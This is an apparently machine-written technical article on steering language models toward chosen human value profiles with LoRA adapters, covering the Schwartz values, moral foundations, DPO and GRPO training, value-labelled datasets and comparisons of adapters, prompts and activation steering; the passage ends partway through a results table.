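# Steering a language model toward chosen human values with adapters: methods, measurement and limits

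## Human values, value profiles and adapters

Value steering means getting a language model's answers to express a chosen set of human values, such as security and tolerance, or care and fairness. The lists of values come from psychology. Developers can steer a pretrained model (the base model) by freezing its weights and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, that changes its behaviour.

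A model steered toward security, meaning the safety and stability of society, should answer "Should we subsidize student loans?" with reasons based on that value. Taking a side is not enough, because a concern for security can support either side. One person may worry about graduates' debt, another about the strain on public finances. In *V-RoLoRA*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) print two answers to almost exactly this request. A model that had only learned to imitate example answers supported subsidies, but its reason was that student loans were no longer necessary now that more minorities and women could prove their worth to employers. That reason is unrelated to security and, if anything, counts against the subsidy. After further training, their model also supported subsidies, but because lighter debts promote long-term economic stability and a harmonious society.

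The two answers take the same stance, but only the one about stability follows the request. Wang and colleagues use "semantic consistency" to mean that the reasoning itself must support the target values. Their example illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is, because it is a single pair that they chose and in which their own method does better.

### The ten Schwartz values

Most work on value steering takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Security, for example, bears on student loans, policing, vaccination and much else, whereas an opinion about student loans concerns one policy. People hold all the values to some degree but rank them differently. The scheme is descriptive and, as Poole and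 Jahanbakhsh (2026) stress in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, does not count any of the values as good or bad in itself.

Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements that every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of the group. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom, is also next to self-direction, at the top.

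| Value | What it aims at | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
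| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

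The circle is the theory's main claim about how values relate. The closer two values lie, the more similar the motives behind them, and the further apart they lie, the more they conflict. Achievement sits beside power because seeking personal success fits well with seeking authority over others. Benevolence lies well away from achievement because seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping people who need one's help. Tradition and conformity are so close that they share one wedge of the circle, with tradition on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the values opposite. Among the four higher-order groups, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

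Schwartz (2022) notes that people pursue conflicting values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, not in a single act. A single answer from a language model is rather like a single act, so under the theory it should be hard for one answer to express both stimulation and tradition, but not both conformity and tradition.

The circle can also be used to predict how opinions relate to values. If an attitude has its highest correlation with one value and its lowest with another, the correlations should decrease step by step around the circle between them. Schwartz tested this with more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who rated the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism and negatively with conformity and tradition. He reports support for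 the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. When researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought might be missing, the new items fitted under the existing ten values. All of this evidence comes from people's answers to questionnaires, so it does not establish that a language model's answers follow the same circle.

The boundaries between the ten values are also a matter of convention. Schwartz has compared the circle to the continuum of colours, which can be divided more or less finely. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19 values and distinguishes all 19 in data from 6,059 people in ten countries. Researchers can merge neighbouring values to recover the original ten. The finer division splits security, for example, into personal and societal security. In an earlier study in Italy, Spain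 and Germany, which the paper discusses, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal security did not predict it. A request for "security" alone is therefore ambiguous, and the student-loans example above avoids the ambiguity by specifying the stability of society.

A value profile describes which values matter to a person or group, and sometimes how much. Written as one number per value, it becomes the target vector that the system receives. Wang and colleagues use ones and zeros, so the student-loans request is a row of ten digits with a one for security and zeros elsewhere. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use graded scores on the 19 values, taken from people's answers to a questionnaire. Ones and zeros show only which values are present and leave out their relative importance, which is part of what Schwartz means by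 a value system.

### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory starts from a different place. It asks which basic concerns lead people to judge an act right or wrong, whereas Schwartz asks what people strive for. The version that matters here has six foundations, each with an opposing vice:

- care (harm), the wish that others be safe, healthy and happy
- fairness (cheating), the wish that people receive equal or equitable treatment
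- liberty (oppression), the wish that people be free to make their own decisions
- loyalty (betrayal), the wish for unity and for people to keep their promises to their group
- authority (subversion), respect for social roles, duties, privacy and order
- sanctity (degradation), the wish for things to be clean, pure and holy

These six foundations come from *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of moral judgements about what chatbots say. Each item pairs a question that asks for an opinion with a chatbot's reply. Annotators wrote down the "rule of thumb" they saw behind the reply, a short statement of what is right or wrong, and labelled the rule with the foundations it rests on. A rule can have several labels. In one item that Wang and colleagues later used for human evaluation, a babysitter had photographed a friend's three-year-old daughter, meaning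 to give the friend the only print, and wondered whether this was creepy. The target for that item combined care, authority and sanctity.

Each foundation in this scheme has a vice as its opposite rather than another foundation, so the scheme has no equivalent of the Schwartz circle. Care and authority may well conflict in a particular case, but the scheme does not predict which pairs of foundations will be hard to combine. The two vocabularies also overlap only partly. Loyalty to a group, for instance, has elements of both benevolence and conformity. A result for one vocabulary may not hold for the other.

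### Steerable pluralism

The usual way of aligning a language model gives it one set of preferences for everybody. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the language model to score well on it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) objects that this fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. It also cites earlier findings that many models lean towards the outlook of wealthy, liberal, white American men. Such a model is less useful to people with a different outlook unless it can be steered towards theirs.

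A model can match a population's average preferences while being wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show this with a made-up case in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Two groups of equal size choose between options A and B, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences is off by 60 percentage points for each group, but its overall split is still 50:50, which is correct.

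Sorensen and colleagues describe three aims that could replace the single average. Under Overton pluralism, a model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as some population does. The third, steerable pluralism, is the aim behind value steering. Let A be a set of attributes, such as values, schools of thought or cultures. A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for a query x and any attribute a in A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning it is consistent with a or follows from it.

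Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A steerable model might be told that access for people with limited mobility comes first, and it then has to explain that priority and follow it coherently. They test whether the answer is faithful to the condition. A change in the answer when the condition changes shows very little, since a model can respond to a label with a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues' wording seems too weak at one point here, because an answer can be consistent with security without ever addressing it. The student-loans request needs the stronger reading, which requires the answer to follow from the value.

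How faithfully a model represents a country can be checked against a survey of its people. It is less obvious who or what should judge fidelity to a value such as security, because there is usually only a definition to compare an answer with, and someone or something must decide whether the answer fits. Sorensen and colleagues suggest human annotators or reward models built for the particular attribute. Wu and Bodhwani, who surveyed 70 works, include value-based work in their main classification only if it also names a group of people whose judgements define success.

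Steerability also leaves open which perspectives a model should be allowed to adopt. Sorensen and colleagues would exclude some, such as hate speech, but concede that any line will be partly arbitrary. They also warn that broad attributes oversimplify the people they describe. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take this as a reason to steer by an individual's value profile rather than by age, gender or party, since members of the same group can differ greatly.

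### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, so each new value profile would need its own full copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred copies would take 35 terabytes. To reduce this storage, the paper introduces low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is now the most common kind of adapter.

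Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying an input vector x by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction, so that the layer's output h becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

A and B are thin matrices. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r, the rank, is a small number such as 8. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to the full width of the output. Training changes only A and B, leaving W frozen. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the correction is initially zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune when the rank changes. Wang and colleagues set α to 32 and r to 8 for several of their comparison methods, which multiplies the correction by 4.

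A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in a model with 8 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B each hold 8 × 4096 = 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. The size of the whole adapter also depends on how many of the model's matrices receive such a pair. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. For GPT-3, with rank 4 and two kinds of attention matrix adapted, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions fit in about 354 gigabytes, including the base model.

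Hu and colleagues conjectured that a low-rank correction can be enough to teach a model a new task, because the change the model needs has low rank even when the weight matrix does not. In their tests, LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning or better. The tests covered tasks such as language understanding, database queries and conversation summaries. None involved values, so the results do not show whether the conjecture holds there.

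LoRA still has practical advantages for value steering. An operator can add the correction to W before use, so the model runs as fast as it would without it. Earlier adapters were extra layers inserted into the network, and two such designs slowed GPT-2 medium by 21% and 30% when it handled one short input at a time. To change profiles, the operator subtracts one correction and adds another. Merging is less convenient when users with different profiles send requests at the same time, because a merged model carries only one correction. The operator then has to keep the adapters separate and accept some delay.

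### Prompting, activation steering and training

LoRA determines which parameters are trained, but does not specify the training data or objective. Value steering also does not require an adapter, since two of the common methods do not train any weights.

Prompting states the requested values in the model's instructions, often with a short definition of each. It takes little compute and is easy to alter, but Wang and colleagues argue that control can weaken when somebody rewords, shortens or drops the prompt.

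Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while generating text. Developers run the model on pairs of texts, one that expresses a value and one that does not, and take the difference between their activations as a direction. Adding that direction during generation pushes answers towards the value, and subtracting it pushes them away.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers by making each next piece of the example more probable. The examples can be as short as a single digit. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from 1 to 6 of statements that express a value. A model trained this way can pick up the stance of its examples but attach a reason that does not fit, as in the student-loans answer.

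Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. Nie and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected answers to weaken a value instead of strengthening it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that does not need example answers to copy. The model writes several answers to one prompt, eight in Wang and colleagues' case, and a scorer rates each. Training then makes the answers that score above their group's average more likely. The scorer here is a value classifier, a smaller model that identifies which values an answer expresses, so the result is limited by how well the classifier recognises security.

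Developers can train A and B with SFT, DPO or GRPO, and they often combine methods. Wang and colleagues begin with SFT and continue with GRPO. Poole and Jahanbakhsh train adapters with DPO and also put the requested values in the prompt.

### Origins

The components of this method existed before they were combined. Schwartz published his ten values in 1992. Hu and colleagues devised LoRA in 2021 to adapt one large model to many tasks, and Ziems and colleagues built their corpus in 2022 to study the moral assumptions of chatbots. In 2023 Kang, Park, Jo and Bak, in *From Values to Opinions*, used fine-tuning to inject value profiles into language models to predict people's stances and behaviour. Sorensen and colleagues formally defined steerable pluralism in 2024.

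Later work differs in how it arranges the adapters. Nie and colleagues, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh, train a separate adapter for each value. Wang and colleagues train a pool of adapters together with a router, a small layer that turns the target vector into mixing weights. The experiments by Nie and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LoRA has worked on a model more than twenty times that size, but for ordinary language tasks, which is weak evidence about how well adapters would steer a much larger model toward a value profile.

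## Specifying the target values and assembling the training data

Before training an adapter, a developer has to choose a format for the target vector and find example answers labeled in that format. Users can only request targets that the format can express. The examples also limit what the model can learn. If few of them combine tradition and stimulation, the adapter gets little training for requests that include both.

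### Four ways to write a target

The simplest target is the row of ones and zeros that Wang and colleagues use, with one digit per value. A zero is ambiguous, because a user who leaves out tradition may not care about it or may want an answer that avoids it. Their training method treats a zero as a request to avoid the value. It rewards an answer for each digit where the request matches the value classifier's output, so expressing an unrequested value lowers the reward. Ones and zeros also can't show the relative importance of values, so Wang and colleagues suggest using whole numbers for intensity, but they have not tried this.

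*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades each of the ten Schwartz values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. It trains a model to rewrite finished answers, so that a separate frozen model can supply the facts. A positive grade means the rewritten answer should promote the value, a negative grade means it should oppose the value, and zero means it should do neither. The scale can distinguish a mild suggestion from strong advocacy, but the reward uses only part of this information because it compares the direction of the target grades and the answer's scores as vectors and ignores their length. If the target is 1 for security and benevolence and 0 for everything else, an answer that scores 0.5 on both and 0 on the rest earns the full reward for values.

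Poole and Jahanbakhsh take their graded targets from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes 57 people and asks respondents to rate from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to themselves. They average the ratings for each of the 19 refined values and then subtract the respondent's mean rating. Someone who averages 4 overall and 5 on security gets +1 for security, and so does someone who averages 3 overall and 4 on security. Subtracting the mean removes differences in how generously people use the scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care about values in general. A negative score is milder here than on Chen and colleagues' scale, because someone who averages 4.5 overall and gives tradition a 4 scores −0.5 but may still be quite fond of tradition.

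Most users would rather describe the values they want in a sentence than specify them as a vector. Chen and colleagues accept instructions such as "Make this response more conservation-oriented" and use two models to convert them into target values. One model estimates how strongly the original answer already expresses each value. The other uses the question, the answer and the instruction to predict a shift for each value. The target is the sum of the two, limited to the range from −1 to 1. If the original answer scores 0.5 on security and the predicted shift is +1, the target is 1, not 1.5. The same instruction therefore produces different targets for different starting answers, so the method suits requests to edit a text better than lasting descriptions of a person's values. Any mistake by either model also carries over into the target.

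### Combinations and conflicts

Ten binary values allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and six foundations allow 2^6 = 64. The 19 refined values allow 524,288, and ten values on a five-step scale allow 5^10, or nearly 9.8 million. No training set will cover every combination in the larger sets, so a model has to generalize from the combinations it is trained on.

Many combinations also include values that conflict. If hedonism is treated as opposed to no other value, 10 of the 45 possible pairs are opposed on Schwartz's circle: six between openness to change and conservation, and four between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. At least one opposed pair appears in 67 of the 120 combinations of three values, and in 870 of all 1,024 combinations. Most of the requests a user can make with a ten-digit vector should therefore be hard to satisfy in a single answer, according to the theory.

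People hold opposed values, so refusing requests that combine them would be a poor solution. But the developer has to decide beforehand what a good answer to a request for both power and benevolence looks like. It might express both values, or weigh them against each other and favor one. Whoever labels the examples needs to use the same rule.

### Selecting values for one question

A complete profile can be the wrong input even when it describes the person accurately. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's comparison, a prompt with a few selected values matched people's profiles better than a prompt with all 19. One of their scenarios concerns the organiser of a coastal town's summer festival. A sports brand wants to stage a windy-day stunt show and a night-time glide with lights across a bay, beside a seagrass restoration and a sandbar where terns roost. The organiser's attitude to tradition is probably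 irrelevant here, but a model that receives all 19 values has to work out which ones matter.

They select the values with a simple product:

s_v = u_v × r_v

Here u_v is the person's centred score for value v, and r_v is the relevance of that value to the question. A language model rates the relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest s_v become the target. If every relevance is 0, as for a purely factual question, the system does not steer the answer.

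The table applies the rule to the festival, with invented numbers and only five values. The person's mean rating is 3.6.

| Value | Rating | u | r | s = u × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 6 | +2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation of nature | 5 | +1.4 | 1 | +1.4 |
| Stimulation | 4 | +0.4 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Conformity | 2 | −1.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Power | 1 | −2.6 | 0 | 0 |

The rule selects stimulation and preservation of nature, and drops tradition even though it is this person's most important value. The two selected values happen to be the two sides of the dilemma. Nature has a much higher score than stimulation, but the scores are used only for selection. The prompt describes both as values that the person holds strongly, without indicating which should take priority.

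The formula as printed also has a flaw, because an irrelevant value always scores 0, which is higher than the score of any relevant value that the person ranks below average. Suppose the person's ratings for stimulation and power were swapped. Stimulation would score −2.6, and power, at +0.4 × 0, would score 0. Nature would still come first, but tradition and power would tie for second, though neither has anything to do with the festival. With 19 values, most of them irrelevant to a given question, this could happen often. A developer can avoid it by considering only values with a positive score and accepting a single target when only one qualifies. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do use the low scores separately. In their prompt, they also name up to two relevant values that the person ranks below average and tell the model to give them less weight.

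Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose two steering directions partly because they found that adding more to a small model tended to weaken each one and risked making the text less coherent. They also point out that their relevance scores are the same for everyone, even though one person may see the festival as a question about nature and another as a question about bored teenagers.

### Where the examples come from

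Arguments are a convenient source of training examples because they already contain reasons. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) presents 9,324 arguments, each with a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise. One argument opposes the conclusion "We should end the use of economic sanctions" on the grounds that sanctions provide security and ensure fair treatment of citizens. It is labeled with two values, societal security and the branch of universalism that covers justice. Wang and colleagues turned such arguments into prompts and answers. The prompt asks what the model would say about the conclusion, and the answer gives the stance, followed by the premise as the reason.

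Most of the arguments (79%) come from a single IBM collection, for which crowdworkers wrote arguments about 71 common controversies. The rest come from five other sources, including a European Union citizens' platform, a Chinese question-and-answer site and a collection of Islamic religious texts. The training portion is even more concentrated, with 4,576 of its 5,393 arguments sharing 46 conclusions, so a model is trained on many reasons about few topics.

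The Moral Integrity Corpus has roughly 38,000 question-and-reply pairs and no follow-up questions. Ziems and colleagues took questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and filtered them for moral vocabulary, which left 217,700. Three chatbots of the time, BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, answered every question. Further filters for moral content and relevance reduced the resulting pairs to about 93,500. Three annotators each wrote a rule of thumb for every pair in a random subset of these. Some rules recur, so the corpus has about 99,000 distinct ones.

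Poole and Jahanbakhsh formed 132 pairs of values from different higher-order groups and had language models write realistic first-person dilemmas in which the two values conflict, each ending in an open request for advice. For each dilemma, the model also wrote two short answers, one for each side, and was instructed to make both defensible. Three validator models then checked that each item asked for advice, that the sides conflicted and that the wording favoured neither. The validators rejected an item if the main value of either answer was not the intended one. The finished set has 1,501 scenarios, compared with the 1,584 that twelve per pair would give.

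Chen and colleagues' dataset, VCR-45K, has 45,442 triplets of a source answer, a target vector and a rewritten answer. It draws on Community Alignment, a dataset of real conversations in which people chose between answers and explained their choice. Chen and colleagues score the values in the chosen and the rejected answer, then use each answer as the desired output for its own vector. The "rewritten" answers are therefore existing answers to the same question and were not written to preserve the facts of another text. The rewriter has to learn to preserve facts through a separate part of its reward.

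### Who labelled the values

Three crowdworkers labelled each argument in ValueEval. They chose from 54 specific values, such as being just, which the dataset groups into 20 categories. Creating ten-digit targets requires merging these categories, which loses distinctions such as the one between personal and societal security.

For the Moral Integrity Corpus, 186 workers in the United States passed a test on the moral foundations before they wrote and labelled their rules. Each rule then went to three new annotators, who labelled it without seeing the conversation. They gave four kinds of label: the moral foundations, whether the reply agrees with the rule, how many people would accept the rule, and how serious it is to break it. Agreement across these ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect, which Ziems and colleagues call fair to moderate. Only a quarter of the workers leaned conservative,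 and the liberal majority put more weight on care and fairness than on the other foundations, which may affect which rules came to mind.

The value-tension scenarios were labelled by majority vote among GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, with no human labellers. GPT-5 had also helped to write the scenarios. Three models from one company are likely to share blind spots, so their majority vote is weaker evidence than that of three independent readers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on earlier studies in which a language model's labels agreed with the human consensus more often than individual annotators did. That standard is fairly easy to meet, since they also cite evidence that even trained annotators agree only moderately about the values in a text.

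VCR-45K combines the two approaches. A language model gave the scores, but it had to treat the person's explanation as true, so an answer that someone preferred for its safety had to score high on security. Explanations usually concern one or two values, so the model had to judge the rest itself. Some answers appear in several comparisons, and Chen and colleagues discarded the 15% whose scores varied most between comparisons. Human evaluators preferred the resulting analyses to those a model produced without explanations, which supports using explanations but does not show how accurate the scores are.

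### How unevenly the combinations occur

Wang and colleagues found that most ValueEval targets have two or three active values and none has more than seven. Targets from the Moral Integrity Corpus mostly have only one, perhaps because a short rule of thumb usually involves a single concern. Wang and colleagues blame this imbalance for part of their difficulty in controlling rare combinations.

It also creates a mismatch with likely use. The values in a ValueEval target are those behind an argument that someone made about the topic, so they are always relevant to it. A person's standing profile might have five or six values set to one, some of them irrelevant to a given question, and ValueEval training data would rarely include such a vector. Selecting values for each question, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh do, should make real requests more like this training data.

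The value-tension scenarios are spread almost evenly because their designers fixed the number for each pair of values, but they are unlike ordinary use. In 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's classifier found 92 that sought personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values. The scenarios also never use compatible values, such as achievement and power, as the main pair, since both come from the same group.

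VCR-45K contains 7,452 different vectors out of 9.8 million possible ones, with an average of about six examples each. The vectors lean towards promoting values rather than opposing them. Self-direction has the highest average score, 0.51, followed by achievement at 0.39, as one would expect from assistants that encourage people to decide for themselves and get things done. Power stays the same between source and target in 83% of cases. Chen and colleagues take such figures as a sign that a model trained on the data will learn to change one value without disturbing the others. But power may equally stay the same because it seldom comes up in the conversations, in which case the model gets little practice in changing it.

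### Checks before training

Counting examples for each value separately can hide missing combinations. A dataset may have thousands of answers that express power and thousands that express benevolence but none that express both. The developer should count combinations, and can fill the important gaps by generating scenarios for a specified pair of values, preferably with people checking a sample of the labels.

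The usual split into training and test data does not show whether a model can handle new combinations of values. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues keep all arguments with the same conclusion in the same portion, so their test measures performance on new topics, but the value combinations may already appear in the training data. The Moral Integrity Corpus uses a looser split, which keeps each question-and-reply pair in one portion. Because three chatbots answered each question, the same question could appear in both training and test data with different replies.

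To test new combinations of values, the developer has to remove some combinations from training while keeping their individual values in other examples. Wang and colleagues removed the rarest 10%. Rare combinations may also be harder or have noisier labels, so it is difficult to tell whether a poor result on them comes from these problems or from the combinations being new. Holding out a few common combinations as well would help to separate the two explanations.

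Labels can also describe what a text is about instead of what it favours. In one item from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a chatbot is asked whether it smokes marijuana illegally and replies that it does, to relax. One rule of thumb for this item, that breaking the law is wrong, is labelled with the value of authority. If a developer copies that label to the reply, the model will learn to respond to a request for authority by admitting to breaking the law. The corpus records whether each reply agrees with its rule, so the developer can drop the replies that don't. Annotators also wrote a revised answer for each rule, either agreeing with it or neutral, and the answers that agree make better examples.

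ValueEval may have a similar problem in places. One premise is a complaint that courts upheld broad state powers when epidemics threatened white Americans and people with political clout. Its labels include power, but it is hard to read as an argument in favour of power. A quick test is to compare the labels of answers that take opposite sides on the same question. Opponents can share a value, so a few matching labels are not evidence of a problem, but if the two sides nearly always have the same labels, the labels probably describe the topic. This is worth checking early because Wang and colleagues train their value classifier on the same kind of labels, then use it both to reward the model and to score it. If those labels describe topics, a model that had only learned to mention the right topics would score well.

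## Training one adapter for each value

The simplest way to use such examples is to train one adapter per value and combine adapters only when a request arrives. Nineteen adapters then cover all 524,288 combinations of the refined values, at least in principle, and a developer can replace the adapter for tradition without retraining the one for power. Poole and Jahanbakhsh follow this plan in four steps:

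1. For each value, collect pairs of answers to the same question, one that expresses the value and one that does not.
2. Train a LoRA adapter on those pairs with DPO, keeping the base model frozen.
3. When a question arrives, select the two values that matter most for this person and this question, and add their adapters to the base model.
4. Generate the answer, with or without a prompt that also describes the selected values.

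### Building the pairs

The training pairs come from the value-tension scenarios, where two short answers take opposite sides of a dilemma. For each pair of values, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used ten of the twelve scenarios for training and kept the other two for tuning and testing. For the stimulation adapter, they took the training scenarios in which exactly one answer clearly expresses stimulation, and made that answer the chosen one and the other the rejected one. This gave them about 137 answer pairs per value.

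Each rejected answer supports the competing value. In a dilemma like the one about the summer festival, the chosen answer for the stimulation adapter would be to stage the stunt show, and the rejected answer would be to protect the seagrass. The adapter for preservation of nature trains on the same two answers with the labels swapped. With ten scenarios for each pair of values, about 7% of one adapter's training data also appears, with the labels swapped, in the training data for the competing value's adapter. If a festival organiser holds both values, the system adds two adapters that were trained to prefer opposite answers to these dilemmas.

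The first adapters, trained on the original short answers, produced brief replies that ignored the trade-offs and scored worse on logic. GPT-4o therefore expanded every answer into full advice before the final training. An adapter learns the length and format of its training answers along with the value, so developers should write those answers in the length and format that users will receive.

The adapters have rank 16 and α = 32, so the correction is multiplied by 2, and they modify the four main matrices in each attention layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, each adapter has about 13.6 million trainable parameters, equal to 0.17% of the model's total. All nineteen adapters fit in roughly half a gigabyte. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that their experiments cost about 900 dollars and used about 24 hours of GPU time.

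### The DPO loss

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, who also train one DPO adapter per value, write the loss as

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

- x is the question, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability of the whole answer y under the model with its adapter.
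- π_ref(y|x) is the probability of the same answer under the reference model, here the frozen base model.
- β is a positive constant that sets how strongly training ties the model to the reference.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all training pairs.

Each logarithm measures how far the adapter has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. The loss falls when the chosen answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's. Before training, the adapter's correction is zero, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the value that Xu and colleagues use, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. Doubling the probability of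 a whole answer is a small change, because an 80-word answer becomes twice as probable if each word becomes about 0.9% more probable.

DPO needs no separate reward model, for a reason that comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Suppose a hidden reward r(x, y) describes which answers people prefer, and training maximises this reward minus a penalty, β log(π/π_ref), for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model then satisfies

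r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) depends on the question but not on the answer. Subtracting the reward of one answer from that of another removes Z(x), which would be very hard to compute. What remains is the expression inside σ, so σ gives the predicted probability that y⁺ would win the comparison. DPO trains the model to make that prediction correctly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can also fall when the rejected answer becomes less probable and the chosen one does not change. Training an adapter for achievement could lower the loss largely by making answers about caring for others less probable. A falling loss does not guarantee that answers express more of the target value, so developers should check that they do.

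### Adapters compared with prompts

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the adapters on 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 people in the United States. For each of the 19 values, they chose eight profiles in which that value was the highest, selecting profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. This selection covers unusual people well, but an average over it does not describe the average user. They combined every profile with 132 test scenarios, one for each pair of values, which gives 20,064 answers per condition. The base model's answers do not depend on the profile, so they needed only 1,320 from it, ten per scenario.

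GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then computed the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile, using only the values relevant to the scenario. A correlation of 1 means that the answer puts the values in the person's order, and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o scored each answer's logical quality, which is how well its reasons support its recommendation, from 1 to 5. They ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated them on Qwen3-8B with less tuning.

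| Condition | Correlation, Llama | Logic, Llama | Correlation, Qwen | Logic, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.131 | 3.995 | 0.096 | 4.074 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.953 | 0.083 | 4.010 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.637 | 0.399 | 2.903 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.811 | 0.541 | 3.488 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 3.460 | 0.343 | 3.239 |
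| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.699 | 0.249 | 3.982 |
| Activation steering and prompt | 0.478 | 3.163 | 0.543 | 2.744 |
| Adapters and prompt | 0.522 | 3.410 | 0.593 | 3.301 |

On Llama, the nineteen adapters alone did no better than a prompt with well-chosen values. Combining them with the prompt raised the correlation by about 0.15 over either method alone.

The Qwen results are less favourable to adapters. On their own, they did much worse than the prompt and also worse than the unselected full profile. Adding them to the prompt still helped, but only by 0.052. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen follows explicit instructions more readily, which leaves less for an adapter to add. It therefore makes sense to test how well a good prompt works on the chosen model before training adapters.

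Most of the selected-value prompt's advantage over the full profile on Llama came from also naming the relevant values that the person ranks low. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed these low-ranked values in a smaller test, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the level of the full profile. The selected-value prompt also did better on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model, with a correlation of 0.354 compared with 0.214 for the full profile. They could not test adapters on Gemini because they had no access to its weights.

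Stronger steering came with weaker reasoning. Logical quality on Llama fell from 3.995 for the base model to 3.41 for adapters with the prompt and 3.163 for activation steering with the prompt. In one scenario, a person whose profile is high in achievement and self-direction must choose between a six-month artistic residency and staying near neighbours and relatives who need help. The base model recommended staying at home. With adapters and the prompt, the model recommended taking the residency and delegating the other commitments. With activation steering and the prompt, it also recommended the residency, but contradicted this advice by warning that staying with the residency might mean missing a chance to create something important. Human readers in the same study marked the adapter answers down much less than GPT-4o did, so part of the measured decline may come from GPT-4o's judging.

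### Differences between values

Alignment was weakest for people whose highest values belong to self-enhancement, such as power and achievement. It was strongest for self-transcendence, followed by conservation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that earlier training has made the model prosocial and cautious, so it more easily expresses values that fit these tendencies than values that conflict with them.

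Their Qwen results allow a closer look. The table gives the rank correlation for people grouped by their highest value.

| Highest value in the profile | Base model | Adapters alone | Prompt alone | Adapters and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Power over resources | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
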